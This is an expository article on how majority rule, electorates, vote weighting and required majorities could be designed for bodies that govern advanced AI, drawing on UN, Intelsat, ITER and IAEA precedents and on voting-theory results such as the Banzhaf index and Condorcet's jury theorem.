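# Designing majority rule and elected leadership in democratic bodies that govern advanced AI

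## Majority rule, elections and the bodies that govern AI

Under majority rule, an option wins when more than half of the votes support it. An election fills an office by vote, such as a chair, a presidency or a seat on a board. Parliaments, companies, clubs and international organisations rely on both, as do some of the organisations that govern artificial intelligence (AI). A governing body for AI is an organisation whose decisions bind or guide those who build or use advanced AI. Its electorate is the people, states or shareholders entitled to vote in it.

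The case for putting AI decisions to a vote rests on older arguments for democracy. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) give the usual ones: voting can make the use of power legitimate, it spreads power among people who count equally, and a large group may notice what a small one misses. They think the case is strongest where a decision burdens outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out, and where the stakes justify the expense of asking them.

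Critics reply that individuals should choose their own AI tools, or that a company serves society best by serving its shareholders. Ovadya and colleagues accept the first point for most decisions, but not for those whose effects spread well beyond the user. They answer the second by arguing that profit and public benefit coincide only where a company bears the costs it causes, which generally takes effective government action. The objection that voting is slow is harder to dismiss. They concede that democratic procedures can be very slow and say that investment in better ones would help, but this has not yet been measured.

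### One ballot, several results

Suppose a body has 100 members, all present, and 45 vote for a proposal, 35 vote against it and 20 abstain. Whether the proposal passes depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes cast for or against | Passes, with 45 of 80 (56%) |
| Plurality | More votes than any other option | Passes, since 45 is the largest number |
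| Absolute majority | More than half of all members, voting or not | Fails, six short of 51 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Two-thirds of the votes cast for or against | Fails, nine short of 54 |
| Consensus | No formal objection from any member | Fails if even one of the 35 objects |

Much of the difference comes from the 20 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* do not count them, because "members present and voting" means members who vote yes or no. The Assembly takes ordinary decisions by a simple majority of those members, and decisions on "important questions", such as the budget or the admission of a new member, by two-thirds. An absolute majority requires 51 votes however many members abstain, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In an opinion on the Assembly's rules, the UN's lawyers distinguished the two kinds of majority and added that the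 Assembly cannot vary the majorities for its own decisions, because the UN Charter sets them.

A supermajority is any required share above one half. Persuading opponents to abstain can help a proposal reach that share more than winning new supporters does. At two-thirds, this proposal would pass with no new supporters if 13 opponents abstained, since 45 votes to 22 is just over two-thirds. It would still fail if all 20 abstainers voted for it, since 65 to 35 falls short.

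A plurality differs from a majority only when there are three or more options. If three candidates get 45, 35 and 20 votes, the first has a plurality but no majority, and wins at once under a plurality rule. The General Assembly's rules for filling a single post instead require a second ballot between the top two. If 16 of the third candidate's 20 voters move to the runner-up and the other 4 to the leader, the runner-up wins by 51 to 49. If 15 move to the runner-up and 5 to the leader, the two tie, and the President of the Assembly draws lots.

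A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. In the General Assembly, a third of the members is enough to open a debate, but a decision requires a majority to be present, which would be 51 in a body of 100. Members who abstain count towards the quorum as long as they stay in the room. If the 35 opponents walk out, 65 members remain, and the proposal passes by 45 votes to 0 with the 20 undecided members abstaining. If the undecided members leave too, only 45 remain and the body cannot make a decision.

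Consensus is a weaker requirement than unanimity. *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), from the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, describes the World Trade Organization's version, in which a decision stands if no member present formally objects, and voting remains as a fallback. Silence therefore counts as consent, and an absent member cannot block a decision. The 35 opponents could let the proposal pass if none of them thought it worth objecting openly. A veto is the power of one member or group to stop a decision alone, and consensus gives a form of it to any member present who is willing to object in public.

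Some bodies do not treat all votes alike. A concurrent majority requires separate majorities in two or more groups. Suppose the 60 members from large states vote 35 to 10 in favor of a proposal, and the 40 from small states vote 25 to 10 against it. The totals are still 45 in favor and 35 against, but the proposal fails because it lacks a majority among the small states' members. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. If one of the 35 opponents held 12 votes instead of one, the proposal would lose 46 to 45.

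The number of votes a member holds is a poor guide to its voting power, which is how often its vote can change the result. If three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a simple majority decides, any two can win together, so the member with 2 votes has as much power as either of the others.

Every rule also needs a default for when no proposal gets the required majority. After a tie, the General Assembly votes again within 48 hours, and a second tie counts as rejection. The effect of a rejection depends on how the proposal is worded. Under an absolute majority the 45 votes fail, so training of an AI model continues if the proposal was to stop it, and stops if the proposal was to permit it. Whoever words the proposal can therefore influence the outcome as much as the voters in the middle.

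Losing one such vote is an ordinary part of majority rule. But if the same 35 members lose on nearly every question that matters to them, they are a persistent minority, and they find little comfort in the fairness of each vote.

### Four kinds of body

The newest intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has states as its members and its seat in Shanghai. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reports that 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its Council is to decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that the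 organisation had 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By that account, the agreement still needed two more ratifications before it would bind any state.

Its future power to bind states is uncertain. Magliveras thinks it might issue legally binding principles, but most of its functions under the agreement concern coordination, shared practice and capacity building. States also vote on purely advisory bodies. The United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* exists to supply evidence to governments. The General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, over US objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

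Multinational AI projects would go further, with several governments building advanced AI together under shared control. One current proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after a satellite consortium and would give countries votes in proportion to their investment. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out this non-binding plan and warns that its specifics are almost certainly off.

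Company boards and trusts already have binding power. *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the standard arrangement, in which shareholders have one vote per share and elect a board that decides by majority and appoints a chief executive. Private companies do most AI development, as Magliveras points out, so shareholder and board votes currently affect AI models more directly than any other votes.

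Karnofsky considers the arrangement a bad fit for a company whose products could change the world, because votes depend on money while the effects fall on everyone. The alternatives also have problems. A nonprofit board has no electorate and may be accountable to nobody in particular. Founders who keep a controlling share are close to dictators. Giving everyone in the world a vote works badly for a small young company whose work few people know or understand. Some companies have tried to find a compromise. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the directors.

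Public assemblies and consultations ask ordinary people for their views, often choosing them by lot so that they resemble the wider population. Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs Community Forums on AI this way. Ovadya and colleagues class the forums as advisory, though intended to be representative, because they inform the company's policies and products but Meta can still decide otherwise.

### What these bodies decide, and what they can take back

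Five decisions come up repeatedly: the rules for a model's behaviour, the release of a model, a halt to training, the budget, and the choice of leaders. A later majority can undo some more easily than others.

If a body rewrites the rules for a model's behaviour, the next version will follow the new rules as far as training succeeds, but the change cannot undo what people did on the old version's advice. Ovadya and colleagues also point to users who depend on a model economically or emotionally, for whom even a correction may be a loss.

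Whether a later vote can reverse a model's release depends on the form of the release. A company can switch off access to a model that runs on its own computers. But once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and no later vote will bring the copies back. Forethought's proposal sets a higher bar for decisions about releasing weights, deployment and a model's basic aims, though a later vote could correct the last two.

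A halt to training is fairly easy to reverse, even though it looks drastic. The developer saves the half-trained model and resumes when the body lifts the halt, having lost time and perhaps a lead over rivals. Wrongly refusing a halt is riskier, because a second vote can correct the mistake only if nothing irreversible has happened in between. Budget decisions are partly reversible, since the body can change next year's budget but can't recover money already spent on chips and electricity. A bad choice of leader is reversible only if the rules allow removal before the term ends.

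Procedural rules can make a decision harder to reverse than its subject requires. The UN General Assembly can adopt an ordinary proposal by a simple majority, but reopening it at the same session takes two-thirds of those voting. In the body of 100, a vote of 45 to 35 would carry the proposal, but 54 of the same 80 voters would have to agree to reconsider it. The body's own rules are even harder to change. Karnofsky calls the choice of a governance system in some sense a one-time thing, because any reform has to go through the existing system.

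A body that votes only on whether to release a model votes too late to shape earlier choices, which a small number of developers have usually made by then. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes choices at each stage of a model's development on which the people affected may have views: whether to use AI for the purpose at all, which data to collect, who labels the data and how to settle conflicting labels, which architecture (the model's basic design) to adopt, and what training should reward.

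Bachmann and colleagues do not expect the public to vote on technical details. People can have preferences about the results of a design, such as its bias or environmental impact, and expert intermediaries such as civil society groups can speak for them on the rest. This leaves open who chooses the intermediaries and how much each group's preferences count. Bachmann and colleagues want those questions settled democratically too, perhaps by a council with expert advisers, but they offer a way to analyse such procedures and have not tried one.

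### The five roles in a decision

A vote can therefore carry a great deal of control or very little. The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues sorts this out by asking which of five roles the voters perform and which stay with the existing authority, such as a company. They borrowed the idea of levels from the scale for self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. At Level 0 the company writes the rules alone. The roles then pass to the public one at a time:

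- Informing (Level 1). A public process makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes.
- Specifying options (Level 2). The process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- Deciding (Level 3). The rules bind the company, within the limits of the question and of what is feasible.
- Initiating (Level 4). The company commits itself beforehand to a binding process whenever a certain event occurs, so it no longer picks the moment.
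- Setting the process itself (Level 5). Public bodies with checks on one another decide when and how such processes take place.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. For example, it might let the public draft its release policy at Level 2, while the rules for its models' behaviour come under Level 4. A binding process can also have an end date.

A company could also write the options itself and promise to obey the result. Say it asks 100 people whether to release a model this month or next month. Sixty of them would rather not release it at all, but the ballot doesn't include that option. The company releases the model whatever the count, and can truthfully announce that a majority chose the date. These voters have the deciding role without the specifying role. That combination has no clear place on the ladder, because each level assumes the ones below it. Even Level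 3 does not fully solve the problem, because until Level 4 the company still chooses when to ask and can limit binding votes to questions it does not mind losing.

Delegates in the UN General Assembly have defences that the 100 people lack. They can submit their own proposals and amendments, and the Assembly votes first on the amendment furthest in substance from the original proposal. They can also ask for a separate vote on part of a text. Sixty delegates who opposed a release could vote it down.

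The public can also lose control after it has given its input. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project of 2023, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and judged principles for a model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one clause in training a model that it deployed. Ovadya and colleagues put the project at Level 1. It would have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles, and Level 3 if Anthropic had made a binding promise to adopt them.

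A body can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to keep or remove individual posts, and its rulings on those posts are Level 4 because they bind Meta. Its broader opinions on policy are only advice, at Level 1. But the board was not designed to represent Meta's users. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta's AI laboratory, address this by judging the quality of a process separately from its power. They assess whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can really bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn that giving binding power to a poor process can commit everyone to a poor decision.

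The choice of a leader raises the same question of who holds which role, and present bodies answer it differently.

| Body | Who votes | Who picks the leader |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Member states, one vote each | The member states elect a President |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (not yet in force in early November 2026) | Member states, in the Council | The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session |
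| Standard company | Shareholders, one vote per share, to elect the board | The board appoints the chief executive |
| Meta's Community Forums | Members of the public, in an advisory role | No elected leader; Meta decides what to do with the results |

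## Deciding who votes and how much each vote counts

A body cannot vote on who its first voters should be, because that vote would already need an electorate. In practice the founders choose, and they tend to choose themselves and whoever they most need to bring in. For a body that governs AI, the main options are states with equal votes, states with votes weighted by population, contributors with votes weighted by how much money they give, shareholders, and individual people.

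### Five possible electorates

Giving every state one vote is the simplest arrangement, and the UN General Assembly uses it. Its defenders point out that states are equal in law, and that a state has more reason to obey rules it had a full say in making. It also avoids disputes over a weighting formula. The main objection is that states differ in population. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, so equal votes give each Tuvaluan about 140,000 times the weight of each Indian.

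Equal votes can also discourage powerful states from joining. The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) tentatively attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, although the review is rough and draws partly on conversations with language models. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI body, that body would have little control over the most advanced models.

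Allocating votes by population treats people, rather than states, equally. But governments would cast the votes, so an authoritarian government would gain votes for citizens who have no real vote at home. India and China would together hold about 35% of the total, which smaller states would probably refuse to accept. The Council of the European Union counts both states and people. Forethought notes that a qualified majority there requires at least 55% of the member states, containing at least 65% of the EU's population.

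Development banks usually weight votes by how much money each member contributes. States pay more willingly for something they can control, and a project to build advanced AI would need a great deal of money. Rich countries sometimes accept a small share of the votes, as the UK and the Netherlands did when they joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1%. But decisions also affect people who have not paid, a problem Karnofsky saw in shareholder votes. Developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to influence the conditions on loans. The World Bank's original lending arm shares out about 5% of its votes equally among members, which reduces the problem only slightly.

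Shareholders are contributors who can sell their votes. Company law already protects them, counting their votes is easy, and they lose money if the company fails. But they can sell their shares and leave if they dislike a decision, an option that someone who loses a job to the company's model doesn't have.

One vote per person, whether cast directly or through representatives, fits the democratic argument best because nobody's interests count for less due to wealth or nationality. It is also the hardest to organise, since no register of the world's people exists, few voters know much about training an AI model, and governments and companies would have to agree to obey the result. Choosing a few hundred people by lot costs less and gives them time to learn, but leaves everyone else without a vote.

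### Should everyone affected have a vote?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. When a factory pollutes a river that flows into another country, the people downstream have no vote on the factory's permit, and the principle explains why that is wrong. The same problem arises with AI on a larger scale. A company in California can release a model that changes the work of translators in Manila, who have no vote in California and no shares in the company.

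The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to turn into a list of voters. Who is affected depends on what the body decides, which depends on who votes. Restricting a model to one country's hospitals may hardly affect foreigners, while publishing its weights may affect everyone. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the consistent solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For advanced AI, that would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly every important question.

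People also have different stakes. A rule about medical advice matters more to a patient who relies on the model than to someone who never uses it, yet each would have one vote. Weighting votes by stake would require someone to measure the stakes, and every group would have a reason to exaggerate its own. Many of the people whom advanced AI may affect most are not yet born, and nobody can check whether a trustee voting on their behalf votes as they would have wished.

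A narrower principle gives the vote only to those whom a decision binds. It works tolerably well for national laws, which bind the people who live under them. It works badly for AI, because rules on training and release bind developers, and the principle would therefore exclude the public that the rules are supposed to protect.

The all-affected principle is more useful as a test of exclusions. For each group without a vote, a designer can ask how badly a wrong decision could hurt it and whether it has other protection, such as a national law that the body can't override. "Intelsat for AGI", Forethought's plan for a multinational AI project, does poorly on this test. It acknowledges that the small group of founding countries is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. The defence is that nothing broader may be feasible.

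### Measuring voting power

The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf applied to weighted voting in 1965. It is based on every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member is critical to a combination if its withdrawal would make the proposal fail. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

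In a body where A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, a proposal needs more than half the votes, or at least 51, to pass.

| Members in favour | Votes | Members whose withdrawal would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

Of the five marks, A has three, B has one and C has one, so their indices are 60%, 20% and 20%. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because either of them can give A the extra vote it needs and the two can't win without A.

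If the requirement rises to two-thirds, or 67 votes, A and C fall short with 51, so only combinations that include both A and B can win. A and B then each have half the power, which is a large gain for B, and C loses all of its power, even though nobody's number of votes has changed. A designer therefore has to choose the weights and the required majority together.

The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, but real members have allies and opponents. If A and C always vote together, B never affects an ordinary decision, whatever its index. The index is therefore a poor forecast of next year's votes. It is better suited to comparing rules for a body that may last decades, when nobody knows what the alliances will be.

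### The square-root rule for unequal states

Voting power also matters when the voters are states of different sizes. The British scientist Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 that if the aim is to give every person in the world equal influence through their government, allocating votes in proportion to population can give large countries too much power.

Suppose each country holds a national vote, and its delegate to an international body votes with the national majority. One citizen changes the final result only if their vote tips the national result and their country's vote tips the international one. The citizen's power is therefore the probability of the first event multiplied by the probability of the second.

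If a country has *N* voters, each as likely to vote yes as no and each deciding independently, the chance that one vote tips the result is about √(2/(π*N*)). This is about 1 in 1,250 in a country of a million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each is only ten times less likely to be decisive. To give voters in both countries equal influence, the larger country's delegate therefore needs ten times the voting power of the smaller country's delegate. More generally, a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

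Penrose's rule is about power, and applying it directly to votes can give one member all the power. For example, three countries with 1 million, 25 million and 100 million voters would have 1, 5 and 10 votes. The largest would have 10 of the 16 votes and win every ordinary decision alone. Votes and power match closely only when there are many members and none of them dominates.

The assumption that people vote independently is also doubtful. People in one country share news, schools and an economy, so their opinions tend to move together. When they do, close national results are much rarer in large countries than they would be if people voted independently, and one voter's chance of deciding the result can fall almost in proportion to population. It is then fairer to give each country a number of votes closer to proportional to its population. No formula for allocating votes, however, can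 make a delegate vote as the country's people wish.

Negotiators have sometimes favored small countries even more than Penrose's square-root rule would. Under the voting rules of F4E (2009), the body that manages Europe's contribution to the ITER fusion reactor, Germany had 5 of the 70 votes, Poland 3 and Malta 1. Germany had about 200 times Malta's population, so the square-root rule would have given it about 14 times Malta's power.

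### Weight for money and for expertise

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Forethought's plan is named after, weighted votes by expected use. The 1964 treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each signatory votes equal to its percentage share of the costs. The United States had 61 votes, the UK 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Japan 2 and Vatican City 0.05. Signatories with fewer than 1.5 votes could get a representative on the governing committee only by pooling their shares.

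Negotiators could bargain even over an apparently neutral measure like use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that they estimated use from international telephone traffic but also counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico qualified.

On ordinary questions the United States could decide with its own 61 votes, but a meeting had a quorum only if representatives with at least 8.5 other votes attended. On fourteen listed matters, including the budget, large contracts and the type of satellite system, a decision required at least 12.5 votes in addition to those 61. The other signatories had only 39 votes between them, so the United States also had a veto.

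These margins determined which allies the United States needed. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the United States could not reach 12.5 without at least one European country. On some matters, including satellite launches, the margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed after 60 days. The three countries' votes were then enough, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not stop it.

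New members reduced everyone's share, but the treaty capped their combined quota at 17%, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (83% of its initial 61%). Forethought's history gives the starting share as 60.1%, which would have let it fall just below half. The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and had a promise of renegotiation. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

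Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because its satellites covered the globe within five years and it made most decisions unanimously. But the United States needed no allied technology to build satellites. To build advanced AI, it relies on chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan, so its allies could demand more. AI also has much greater military value, which may make the United States less willing to share control.

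The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires members' votes to reflect their contributions to ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. The treaty also requires unanimity for the total budget, changes in cost sharing, the choice of Director-General, new members and the voting weights. On most other questions, the seven members must try to reach consensus and use weighted votes only if that fails.

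Forethought gives the EU's share of ITER's votes as 45%, against about 10% for any other member. Those figures understate the EU's advantage. If the other six members split the remaining 55% equally and decisions required more than half of the votes, the EU would win with any one partner and lose only if all six opposed it. Its vote would settle the result in 62 of the 64 ways the other six can vote. Its Banzhaf index would be 84%, and each other member's less than 3%. The treaty leaves the actual decision rule to the ITER Council.

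The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, gives countries with the most nuclear expertise seats on its Board of Governors rather than extra votes. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board each year designates the ten member countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It also designates the most advanced country from any of eight regions not represented among those ten. The full membership elects 22 more countries for two-year terms, with most of these seats tied to particular regions. Each country on the board has one vote. Designated countries can return every year, but elected countries must step down when their term ends.

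The agency's founders argued over board seats in ways that could also apply to AI. Mayhew (2026) reports in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* that Belgium, a uranium producer, thought producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without them. India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Egypt wanted countries to prove their claims to be advanced. A working group later tried six formulas for allocating seats and concluded in 1988 that no single factor was enough.

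An AI body with seats for the most advanced states would have the same problem. Counting chips, researchers or leading models would produce different lists of those states, and under the atomic agency's system the sitting board would choose between them. The benefit of reserving seats this way is that the states able to build the technology, whose cooperation the body most needs, are always represented.

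Elected seats can also exclude some members. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state can stand for election to the board only if it belongs to a regional group, and a group can refuse to admit it. Kazakhstan tried to join a group for more than 30 years. According to Mayhew, the Far East group admitted it only after it announced in 2025 that it would run against the Philippines for that group's seat. Twelve members still belong to no group. In 1999 the agency's members agreed to enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43, but by 2025 only 68 of the 120 members needed had accepted the change.

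### Who would control "Intelsat for AGI"?

Forethought's plan mixes several of these principles. The United States would get 52% of the equity. Eight other founders would share 15%: the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which agree not to train frontier models on their own. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

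In Forethought's proposal, countries vote in proportion to their equity, and a simple majority settles most questions. The United States would hold a majority, so it would decide those questions alone. Every other country's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, would be zero, so a country that bought 20% of the equity would have no more power over an ordinary decision than one that bought none. Forethought accepts this to make American participation more likely and decisions faster.

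Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, need a concurrent majority of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could veto any such decision, since everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block one, because only five founders would be left to support it.

Even voting together, the nine founders would have 67% of the vote, just above the 66.7% they need. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally and one of them dissented, the rest would have 65.1% and would need votes from countries outside the group, which would give those countries some influence over major decisions.

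Companies and individuals get a share of the profits but no vote, whereas all of the above assumes that every share of the equity carries a vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds on its own. It would reach exactly two-thirds once companies held 22 points. The project might start in this position if unsold equity carries no votes.

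The draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves some doubt about whether the 10% of equity for countries in good standing carries votes, which affects the American share of the vote. The treaty makes votes proportional to equity, which suggests that it does. But it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of votes | Two-thirds alone? |
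|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | No |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | Yes |

The main text and the draft treaty also differ on what a major decision requires. Under the main text, the United States would need five other founders even if it had two-thirds of the votes. It would have about 25% of the voting power and each of the others just over 9%, so New Zealand would count as much as Japan. The draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds of votes. If companies had bought the 23%, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty and rulings on which countries are in good standing. The other founders would have to rely on the technical safeguards that the plan shares among them.

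This looks like a drafting error and is easy to fix. The treaty could repeat the requirement for six founders, or it could use the original Intelsat's formula, which required a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member. The largest member can never satisfy that formula alone, no matter how few shares carry votes.

### Selling votes to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares open to investors worldwide. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. Unlike in Forethought's plan, private investors would have votes as well as profits.

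Influence would depend on shareholding, though not necessarily with one vote per share. Bostrom's illustrative example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. An investor's share of the votes could therefore differ greatly from their share of the profits. If a company had 990 shares with one vote each and 10 with 1,000 votes each, the holders of those 10 would have 1% of the shares and 91% of the votes. A 20% limit on each country's shares would not stop one country from controlling the company unless the limit also applied to votes.

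Bostrom's main argument is that a company would be more widely owned than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership and 0.96 for a nationalised project, even if all Americans had an equal stake. The comparison is reasonable for profits but less informative about control, because a group with just over half of the votes has all of the power.

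Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, a purely American project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them and let those people decide how to vote, but the proposal doesn't require this. Forethought's plan at least reserves equity for countries that invest nothing, although any votes attached to it would make no difference on ordinary questions.

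The proposal has practical advantages over a new intergovernmental project. It uses existing company law, can start without a treaty, and needs less public money. Bostrom also expects wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries to resist any attempt by the host government to seize the company. But he thinks other countries might see an intergovernmental project as more legitimate and get better tax terms from it.

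If the company were American, the US government could block a product or halt the development of more advanced models, whatever the shareholders decided. A foreign investor's vote would therefore count only on questions the government left to the company.

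## Setting the majority a decision needs

Once the founders of a body have chosen its voters, they have to decide how many must agree. Most start from a simple majority, and there are good mathematical arguments for doing so. But each argument depends on assumptions about the voters and the question, and several of those assumptions fit decisions about advanced AI poorly.

### The case for a simple majority

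In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, explain them roughly as follows:

- Decisiveness: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes. A tie counts as a result.
- Anonymity: it matters how many people vote for each option, but not who they are.
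- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: gaining votes never hurts an option, and if the two options are tied, one voter changing sides is enough to break the tie.

Suppose 100 members split 50 to 50. If they all switched sides, each option would still have 50 votes, so anonymity requires the same result as before. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie stays the same when reversed, so the result must be a tie. If one member then changes sides, making it 51 to 49, positive responsiveness gives the win to the option with 51, and further votes for that option can't take the win away. The option with more votes therefore always wins, which is simple majority rule.

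The theorem is only as persuasive as its conditions, and many bodies have reasons to drop one of them. Weighted voting violates anonymity. A two-thirds rule violates neutrality, because in a body of 100 a proposal needs 67 votes to pass but its opponents need only 34 to defeat it. *Majority Decision*, a chapter on the history and theory of voting, points out that even ordinary tie-breaks violate a condition. A chair's casting vote violates anonymity, a rule that tied proposals fail violates neutrality, and drawing lots violates a strict version of neutrality. The chapter reasonably concludes that some violations are quite harmless.

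The political scientist Douglas Rae asked which rule gives a single member the best chance of agreeing with the results when that member doesn't yet know what questions will come up. His answer was a simple majority. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that this is correct if each member is equally likely to vote yes or no and votes independently of the others.

In a body of five, the result matches a member's vote 69% of the time if a proposal needs three votes to pass, 62.5% if it needs four, and 53% if it needs all five. A member always gets the result it voted for when its vote is decisive, and gets it by chance half the time otherwise. The advantage is much smaller in large bodies. With 101 members, the figure is 54% under a simple majority and barely above 50% under a two-thirds rule.

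The 69% figure treats members' votes as coin tosses, but members of a persistent minority would get their way less often. The calculation also ignores how much each member cares. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, allow for differences in intensity and still find that majority rule gives members the highest expected benefit in many settings. But in some settings where members' preferences are correlated, another rule would be better for everyone.

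### When more voters judge better

Some votes are more about what members think is true than about what they want. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that in such votes a majority can be right much more often than any single voter. If each of 11 voters is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters it is right about 98% of the time, because in a larger group the share of voters who are right is more likely to be close to 60%, and so above half. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is wrong about 98% of the time.

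Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus is such a question, at least in principle, but how much unemployment people should accept in return for faster medical research may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) allows that moral questions could also have right answers, but only if the answer does not depend on the vote.

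A bigger problem is that members' votes may not be independent. Members deciding whether to release a model may have little information besides the developer's own briefings. If they all vote as the briefings suggest, and the briefings are right 60% of the time, then a vote of 101 members is right 60% of the time, the same as one member deciding alone.

Suppose instead that the members think for themselves but all read the same briefing. The briefing supports the right conclusion 70% of the time, and each member independently reaches the conclusion it supports 75% of the time. Each member is still right 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). As members are added, the majority becomes nearly certain to follow the briefing, even when the briefing is wrong.

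| Members | Separate evidence | Same briefing, own interpretation | Same briefing, copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% | 60% |

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved the general result that, as a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches but doesn't exceed the chance that the shared evidence isn't misleading. A secret ballot doesn't help, because members who can't influence each other are still all influenced by the same briefing.

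A body in this position gains more from adding sources of information than from adding members. If three evaluators test the model independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, more often than any number of members who all read one briefing. The evaluators would need different methods and different funders, since evaluators who run the same tests on the same version of a model will share many of their mistakes.

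Discussion before the vote makes members' opinions more alike, which reduces their independence, but it also spreads information that only a few members had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, discussion usually improves decisions, although a bad opinion leader can lead a group into error.

### Should experts decide instead?

If some people are better judges than others, adding members can make a body's decisions worse. One expert who is right 80% of the time does better than a majority vote of 11 members who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. It takes 17 such members to match the expert. If the members all depend on a single briefing that is right 70% of the time, they can't match the expert however many of them there are.

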